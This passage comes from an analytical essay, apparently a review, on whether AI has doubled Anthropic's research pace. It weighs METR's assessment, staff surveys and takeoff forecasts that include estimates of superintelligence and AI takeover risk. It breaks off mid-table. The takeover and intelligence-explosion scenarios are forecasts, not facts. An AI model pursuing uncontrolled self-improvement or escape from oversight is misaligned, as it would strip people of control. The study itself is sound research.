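nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that the pseudonymous blogger started in 2024, offers a more specific alternative. In mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, the best scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast. Most of that was due to OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but they do show one of about the same size in late 2025. The blogger asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. On this reading, each company has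 doubled its pace once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

This is a serious objection. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted for a year, but so did OpenAI's, so its persistence alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. OpenAI's staff also use coding agents, so if agents can double a company's pace, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time. The public scores show no second speed-up, although they leave out OpenAI's unreleased models. METR answers that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, whatever started the acceleration, but most of its reasons are in the evidence that Anthropic removed. The doubling is therefore better supported than the 80 per cent figure.

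Even taken at face value, the 80 per cent figure means that AI has not quite doubled Anthropic's pace. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the company would now be moving at 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplies its current pace by about 1.7. That multiplier would be higher if progress without AI would have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

### A twelvefold speedup at the desk

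Anthropic's staff also answered informal polls on the messaging service Slack by choosing an emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this little weight because people had hardly thought about their answers.

The poll also measured labour uplift, not the company's overall pace. Under the assumptions of the first section's example, a true twelvefold uplift would make software improve about 3.5 times as fast and multiply the company's overall pace by about 2.2. A fourfold uplift would multiply that pace by 1.5. So staff could misjudge their own speed by a factor of three without changing the overall estimate very much. The poll is compatible with METR's figure but is only weak evidence for it.

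It is also unclear what people mean by such answers, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward interpretation, under which AI would be as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do everything, even meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

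METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that a survey of people who used the model provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no".

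### How much of the work AI does

Records of the work itself avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of it. Output per engineer had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

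Tom's Hardware reports several more of Anthropic's figures. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its products and systems. In May 2026 it succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

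These numbers show that AI is rapidly getting better at writing code, but Amdahl's law limits how much that speeds up research. If a researcher used to spend 30 per cent of the working week writing code and AI now does 80 per cent of that instantly, the researcher becomes only about 1.3 times as fast, unless faster coding also changes the rest of the work.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the labour uplift from the eightfold increase in code. Under every standard economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. But this assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

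Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the 26 per cent of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision in August probably included few of the most important steps. METR's evidence is mainly about people doing research faster with AI's help.

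### What outsiders cannot check

METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of performance, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

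The redacted evidence does not seem to settle the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

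Even with full publication, the index would measure ability less precisely as models approach full marks. In the formula above, with k set to 1, a model whose ability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above should score 88 per cent. Going from four units to five raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent, so a few faulty questions could hide the improvement or create a false one. Models increasingly score near full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks, and new benchmarks take time to build.

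The benchmarks also consist of tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. In tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models did much worse at designing evaluations and judging arguments. If Anthropic's models are improving more slowly at deciding what to research than at these tasks, the index would overstate how much each new model adds to the feedback loop.

Other companies may not have sped up by the same amount. Anthropic might use its own models more effectively than its competitors use theirs, or it might have started further behind. A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google would help separate the effect of AI from Anthropic's history, especially if it showed whether that company had accelerated again in 2026.

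### No bottleneck in sight

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how close any of them might be.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks but not the more moderate ones. The formula from the section on bottlenecks gives a similar answer. If half of Anthropic's progress comes from software, AI would have to make software improve more than twice as fast to account for the speedup METR attributes to AI. With labour and compute weighted equally, that rules out an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 or less. An elasticity of 0.71 is still possible, but if compute has a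 weight of two thirds, the software speedup at that elasticity is limited to 2.8 times, and Anthropic could already be close to that limit.

Davidson adds that many algorithmic improvements may depend on larger training runs. Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period, so METR's assessment does not show what would have happened with a fixed number of chips. It is better evidence that AI can speed up a company that keeps buying hardware than that software progress could accelerate without more hardware.

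### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic had set a doubled pace of progress as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it plans to take as its models become more capable. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect two years of progress in one year, if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the speedup and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

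The second test has a strict baseline. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it ever made without such help. METR's figure of about 2 is relative to March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period. The calculation above gave a figure of about 1.7 relative to Anthropic today without AI. Cotra nevertheless read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold, which is quite possible given the range of 1.3 to 3.

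In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speedup in 2025, but thought that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

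METR had access to the private version and found it less clear-cut. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so METR's criticism is fair.

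METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. In its review of the February report, METR had warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which both groups were trying to measure by the summer.

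Anthropic's position then changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares. On 26 October it warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. The next day, the company told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

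The determination does not confirm METR's measurement. Anthropic wrote that it based the determination on expectations for future models and the company's overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the policy has a good reason to allow this. By the time a benchmark trend shows a faster pace, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waited for proof would take its precautions too late. Those precautions include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems.

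The policy's requirement about future acceleration is directly relevant to takeoff speed. If Anthropic applied its own definition, it thinks the doubled pace is likely to rise further as the trend continues. It has not said which future models it expects to speed up its research, by how much, or when.

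## Forecasts that start from a doubled pace

Anthropic has not published a forecast of how its pace will change, but outsiders have. Cotra's essay appeared the day after METR's report, and four days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates for automated AI research much earlier. Both forecasts start from the doubled pace. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought starts later, when AI has taken over all of a company's research. They chose their assumptions more than a year before anyone had measured a doubling, so their simulation is a useful check on the other two forecasts.

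### Cotra's calculation

Cotra estimates that software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. The figure is three if software used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. If labour and experiment compute count equally, the labour uplift needed is the square of her two-to-three range, or four to nine. It rises to about ten because the easier ideas get used up. That is close to the average of 12 in Anthropic's informal staff poll. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

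She bases her case for compounding on the size of the uplift. If researchers now do in a month what used to take them a year, the models they are building should soon let them do it in less than a month, and they would then build the next models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Diminishing returns in the same figures

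A tenfold uplift that only doubles the pace also suggests steep diminishing returns. On Cotra's assumptions, with software supplying half of progress, a company would need a 49-fold uplift to reach four times its old pace, a 361-fold uplift to reach ten times and a roughly 40,000-fold uplift to reach a hundred times. The true requirements would be higher, because these figures leave out the growing difficulty of research.

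Diminishing returns don't rule out compounding, because better AI also supplies more uplift. The next table gives a rough calculation of how this could turn out. It assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, and that AI's uplift grew from nothing to its present level over the two years' worth of progress Anthropic made up to October 2026. Each further year's worth of progress multiplies the uplift by the same factor as before. The numbers of people and chips keep growing at their old rates. Software used to double every eight months and has been improving three times as fast for the past six months.

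| Fall in pace with each software doubling | Uplift needed today | 4 times the old pace | 10 times | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 9 | 7 months | 10 months | Infinite after 13 months |
| 16% (β = 0.25) | 15 | 11 months | 18 months | Infinite after 25 months |
| 29% (β = 0.5) | 25 | 32 months | Never | Levels off at 4.5 times |
| 50% (β = 1) | 72 | Never | Never | Stays at about 2 times |

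With a β of zero, the result is close to Cotra's naive extrapolation. An uplift of 10 to 12 implies a β below 0.25, so if her figures are right, the doubled pace should compound. Historical data give less support for compounding. When Ho and Whitfill counted both staff and compute at OpenAI, they got an r just below 1, which roughly matches the bottom row. But at that β, AI could have caused the doubling only by making researchers about 72 times as fast, and even Anthropic's staff don't report a speedup near that size. Someone who accepts the historical estimate should therefore doubt that AI caused most of the doubling.

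The calculation also depends on the uplift continuing to multiply. With a β of 0.25, each year's worth of progress has to raise the uplift almost fourfold. If the uplift only doubled each time, the pace would level off at about 2.9 times the old rate. That could easily happen once AI writes nearly all of the code, because getting better at coding would then save researchers little time. But Amdahl's law implies that the largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks.

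Davidson divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's report implies about each. Higher scores on the capabilities index bring more research labour, more labour brings more total research effort, and more effort brings higher scores. He now thinks the first link is much stronger, because Anthropic gained so much labour from only two years' worth of progress on the index. He has changed his mind less about the second, since computing power could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. The third looks a bit stronger, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier.

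By Davidson's reasoning, sceptics must accept that if AI did not supply much extra labour, either research effort was more productive than people had thought, or hiring or experiment compute grew unusually fast. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way".

### A simulation that starts from full automation

In 2023, Davidson built a model of AI progress driven by growing computing power. It included research on hardware, rising spending on chips and the effects of automating only part of the work. The 2025 simulation by Davidson and Houlden holds the supply of chips fixed and follows only software. It starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour.

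Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that full automation would make software improve eight times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024. A simple economic calculation gives a higher figure, about 15 times. If labour and compute count equally, researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress 5.5 times as fast (the square root of 30). Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Surveys of AI researchers implied between 10 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easier improvements before full automation. Anthropic may now be using weaker AI to find those improvements. If its software is already improving two to three times as fast as before, reaching eight times would take roughly another threefold increase.

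Progress after the jump depends on the returns to research effort, r. Davidson and Houlden start with an r of 1.4, estimated from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after initial training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past improvements needed ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by 2030. Without the doubling, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. The evidence for the doubling came from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, so the median of 1.2 is not a firm basis for predicting an acceleration.

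The third main assumption is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden assume 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. About four of those orders of magnitude would just make AI as efficient at learning as a person.

They then ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
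|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They round the two one-year figures to 60 and 20 per cent. Software supplied only half of recent progress, so three years' worth of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. They think sustaining a thirtyfold pace for a year would require either a new approach to AI or software limits that are about 30 orders of magnitude away.

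In their equations, the result depends most on r. With every parameter at its median, the company makes about four years of progress in the first year. Raising only r from the bottom of its range (0.4) to the top (3.6) increases that from one year to about eleven, by which point software has nearly reached its limit. Raising only the initial speedup from 2 to 32 increases it from 1.1 years to 6.5, and changing only the distance to the limit gives results between 3.3 and 5.1 years. So a company whose software only doubled its pace at full automation would make little more than a normal year's progress on fixed chips, unless r was well above 1.2.

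### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027. Its later forecasts moved in both directions. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent.

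The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

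The August update included a simple way to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. It tracks the gain over working without AI, which is 1 when AI makes a programmer twice as fast. Kokotajlo estimated that this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would need a twentyfold uplift, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, which gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's surveys showed faster growth, from an uplift of 1.25 to one of 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo used a slower rate partly out of deference to other researchers, and he started from an uplift of 2 because he thought employees probably overestimated their gains.

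After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its past pace. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that pace by November. Like the AI Futures Project, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected slower progress, according to Mowshowitz, with a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

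To compare the new figure with *AI 2027*, the group reproduced the scenario's trend with a model. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the scenario's fictional company reached a 1.7-fold pace only around April 2027, so Anthropic would be about five months ahead. The scenario therefore placed AI's speedup of research too late, even though it placed most measurable results too early. The revision of December 2025 had made the error about the speedup worse.

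### Filtering simulated histories

To forecast from the 1.7 figure, Lifland and colleagues used the existing model, which draws values for its uncertain parameters at random and simulates AI progress from them. They kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's evidence and based the forecast on what happens next in those histories. Before this filtering, fewer than 4% of the histories from Kokotajlo's version would reach a pace of 1.7 by November 2026.

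In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. An AI roughly meets that standard when a company would rather rely entirely on it than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The date is later if the histories also have to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because many of those that reach 1.7 in November were still below 1.2 in May and so were accelerating faster than Anthropic appears to have been.

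Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model is right about how AI speeds up research. But when the evidence falls in the most extreme 4 per cent of the forecast, the model may be wrong. In the median history that passes the filter, AI already had the research judgement of a typical human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's tests, in which even the best models' designs for new evaluations were close to the minimum standard. If Anthropic's speedup came mostly from coding, which Davidson considers possible, the model could reproduce it by overstating AI's judgement. AI would then be further from becoming a superhuman researcher than the filtered histories imply. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

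### Extrapolation without a feedback loop

Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler forecasts. One assumes that AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent faster rate, with no further acceleration, until it reaches the level of a superhuman researcher. That gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating the uplift reported by staff exponentially gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's data on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. Todd made a similar extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the company is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year.

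A superhuman researcher arrives five to seven months earlier in the filtered histories than on the straight line. Part of that difference comes from further automation, which the straight line leaves out, and part from the filtered histories starting at a higher level of judgement. Most of the group's change of mind doesn't depend on compounding, because on the group's assumptions AI research would still be fully automated in 2027 if the pace stayed at its present level.

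The extrapolations and the filtered histories don't independently confirm each other, because they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic. The figure of 1.7 also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the speedup, and there is little public evidence for that guess. If Anthropic's pace had risen by only 30 per cent, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, and AI had caused 80 per cent of that rise, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold. The original model would then need much less correction.

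The forecasters who signed the update all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the 2027 forecast coming true slightly below 50 per cent, and points out that small differences in an accelerating trend can move the dates a lot.

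The forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Starts from | Does AI keep raising the pace? | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | Doubled pace, uplift of about 10 | Yes | Superintelligence within a year | Uplift outgrows the difficulty of research |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation, fixed chips | Only while r is above 1 | About 60% for 3 years' progress in one, 20% for 10 | The value of r |
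| Lifland and colleagues, filtered histories | 1.7-fold pace due to AI | Yes | Superhuman researcher in February 2027 | The old model is right about what caused the speedup |
| Same, research judgement | Recent rate of improvement | No | July or September 2027 | How far AI's judgement still has to improve |
| Same, labour uplift | Staff reports | No | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own gains correctly |

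Only Davidson and Houlden's forecast covers how much faster AI would improve after full automation. The other results are dates, and almost any pace of progress could follow an early date for full automation. For instance, if r were well below 1, Anthropic could automate its research in 2027 and its progress could immediately speed up several-fold, then slow down.

### What 2027 could show

The clearest sign of compounding would be a pace that keeps rising without a matching increase in people or chips. Anthropic's index gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and nearly 30 a year afterwards. With a β of 0.25, the calculation behind the first table gives these further gains from October 2026.

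| What happens to the uplift | Points gained by April 2027 | By October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at its present level, so the boost fades | 14 | 26 |
| It grows just fast enough to hold the doubled pace | 15 | 30 |
| It keeps multiplying, so progress compounds | 18 | 45 |

By April the three cases would be almost impossible to tell apart, because a single model's score can be uncertain by four points or more. By October a compounding pace should stand out if the benchmarks can still measure the models, but a fading boost would still look much like a steady pace. Telling those two apart would probably take another year or a more direct measurement.

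Repeating METR's pilot trial with each new model would help show whether AI's help is levelling off or progress is compounding. If AI's help is levelling off, the factor by which each new model multiplies uplift should shrink towards 1, even if total uplift is still high. If progress is compounding, each point on the index should keep bringing a large gain, on work that needs judgement as well as on code. A company could show this before its benchmark trend changed, because researchers start using a new model months before the models they build with it are finished.

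The time between models is also informative. 凤凰网 suggests checking whether AI helps a company deliver its next model sooner, and whether that model then shortens the following cycle too. A one-time speedup could explain one short cycle, but several in a row would be harder to explain, as long as each model improved by as much as its predecessors did.

There is also some evidence of acceleration at a second company, OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of how well the company's models predict text after their initial training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe it as showing remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. This weakens the argument that only Anthropic sped up in that period. But the graph doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI's help and how much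 from larger training runs.

Deliberate delays could hide compounding. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A two-week wait should therefore have little effect on the index over a year, but a longer pause in training could make a company appear to have levelled off while its AI was still adding to its pace.

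## What experts and forecasters expect

Only a few people have made formal forecasts that start from a doubled pace, and several of them work together. Surveys and interviews show whether others who follow AI closely share their expectations, and where they disagree.

### A survey about a threefold pace

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, with direct questions about accelerating AI progress. The respondents were eight experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who are not AI experts but have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the group does not represent AI experts in general.

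The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require three times the earlier pace. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' to 18 per cent. The surveyed experts thought a threefold pace more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

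By November 2026, Anthropic's pace of progress had apparently doubled, although nobody had yet shown that AI could beat people on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters would have found such a demonstration the most persuasive sign.

A doubling doesn't settle the survey's question, however. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 to 2028. Suppose that AI progress in general follows Anthropic's, and that the pace from 2018 to 2024 was about the same as METR's later baseline. If progress began the period at twice the old pace and sped up evenly, it would have to reach four times that pace by the end of 2028 to average three times. The answer therefore depends largely on whether the doubling compounds. In the rough calculation based on Cotra's assumptions, progress would easily exceed an average of three times the old pace with a β of 0.25, almost exactly match it with a β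 of 0.5, and fall short with a β of 1.

On that basis, 8 per cent now looks too low. Twenty per cent is easier to defend, at least for someone who doubts that other companies have sped up as much or that AI caused most of Anthropic's doubling. But neither median was very reliable to begin with. The median of eight experts' answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one person's change of mind can move it. On several questions, the participants' answers differed by orders of magnitude.

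### A larger panel with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute has not asked the panel METR's exact question, but the panel's dates for advanced AI bear on takeoff speed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026. The panel considered AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

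Those dates suggest that the panel did not expect AI research to speed itself up dramatically within a few years. But the panel answered six months before METR's report, and AI had nearly reached one of its forecasts before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

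The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by about 2030. If this measure has since doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported for time horizons in November, AI passed eight hours in about October 2026.

The panel had made a similar mistake in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, which makes the jump look less dramatic. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

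The choice of participants can also shift the dates by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that an online survey about AI progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That is 20 years earlier than the expert panel's date, even though the standard is harder to meet. Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, so it probably attracted people who already took that view seriously.

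### Researchers inside and outside AI companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. But 16 raised technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

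Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. In METR's tests a year later, the models were weak at designing evaluations, which fits this view.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

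The participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers had watched AI overcome one objection after another, and people who believe strongly in AI tend to leave universities for companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one PhD student said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

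Company researchers probably had better evidence about how much AI was already helping, because they use models before the public does. METR's finding at Anthropic supports them on that point. Their private knowledge is less useful for predicting whether the speedup will compound, because that depends on more advanced AI that nobody has built yet.

The interviews can't show how common each view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. Ten of them came through recommendations and professional contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. Another seven had written about self-improving AI or related subjects, so the group had probably thought about an intelligence explosion far more than most AI researchers.

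### Erdil and Kokotajlo on a fixed supply of chips

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the study that estimated r for chess engines and other software. Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent.

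Erdil traces the difference to one assumption, that software could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Such an explosion would require better AI to use the same resources so much more efficiently that the loop continued through many orders of magnitude before it faded. Erdil's rough example is ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years.

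Kokotajlo's forecast depends on two steps succeeding before 2029. First, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. Second, he expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and to remove AI's present weaknesses fairly quickly, including its need for far more data than people need. If each step had a 75 per cent chance, for example, the chance of both would be 56 per cent.

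The results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation are closer to Erdil's view on the second step. Even assuming full automation, the simulated chance of progress on the scale of his example was less than 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's forecast may require less progress than that, because AI that can do all of a company's research may not be ten years' work away from surpassing human experts in other fields. His forecast also draws on METR's evidence, which did not exist when Davidson and Houlden chose their assumptions. Still, a forecast of more than 50 per cent is high given how little anyone knows about r on fixed hardware.

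The two men also made predictions for 2027. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If Erdil's predictions came true, that would not count against Kokotajlo, because AI on the way to superintelligence would probably pass those milestones too. If 2027 passed without full automation of AI research, that would count only modestly against Kokotajlo, because he gives that year little more than even odds.

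### Christiano's shorter forecast

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would include a slower phase lasting years, now thinks very rapid progress could begin within months. In an interview on 16 November (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. If the chance of superintelligence were also a third in the following year, the chance over the two years would be 56 per cent, close to Kokotajlo's view. Erdil says he disagrees with both Christiano and Kokotajlo for the same reason.

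Christiano bases his reasoning on the feedback loop. In a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that companies are increasingly automating AI development, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two recent developments changed his view: METR's finding about Anthropic, and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

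The mathematical results are strong evidence of what AI can do, but weaker evidence of how fast AI can improve AI. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof and experiments need few chips, while many ideas for improving AI need an expensive training run to test.

Christiano's new forecast doesn't necessarily contradict his old one. His test for a slow takeoff was whether the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. That could still happen if superintelligence arrived in 2027, because building robots, factories and power stations could take long enough. But he now sees a substantial chance that AI will surpass people before there is much warning in the wider economy.

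The table compares forecasts by Erdil, Kokotajlo and Christiano with the two medians from METR's pilot and a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
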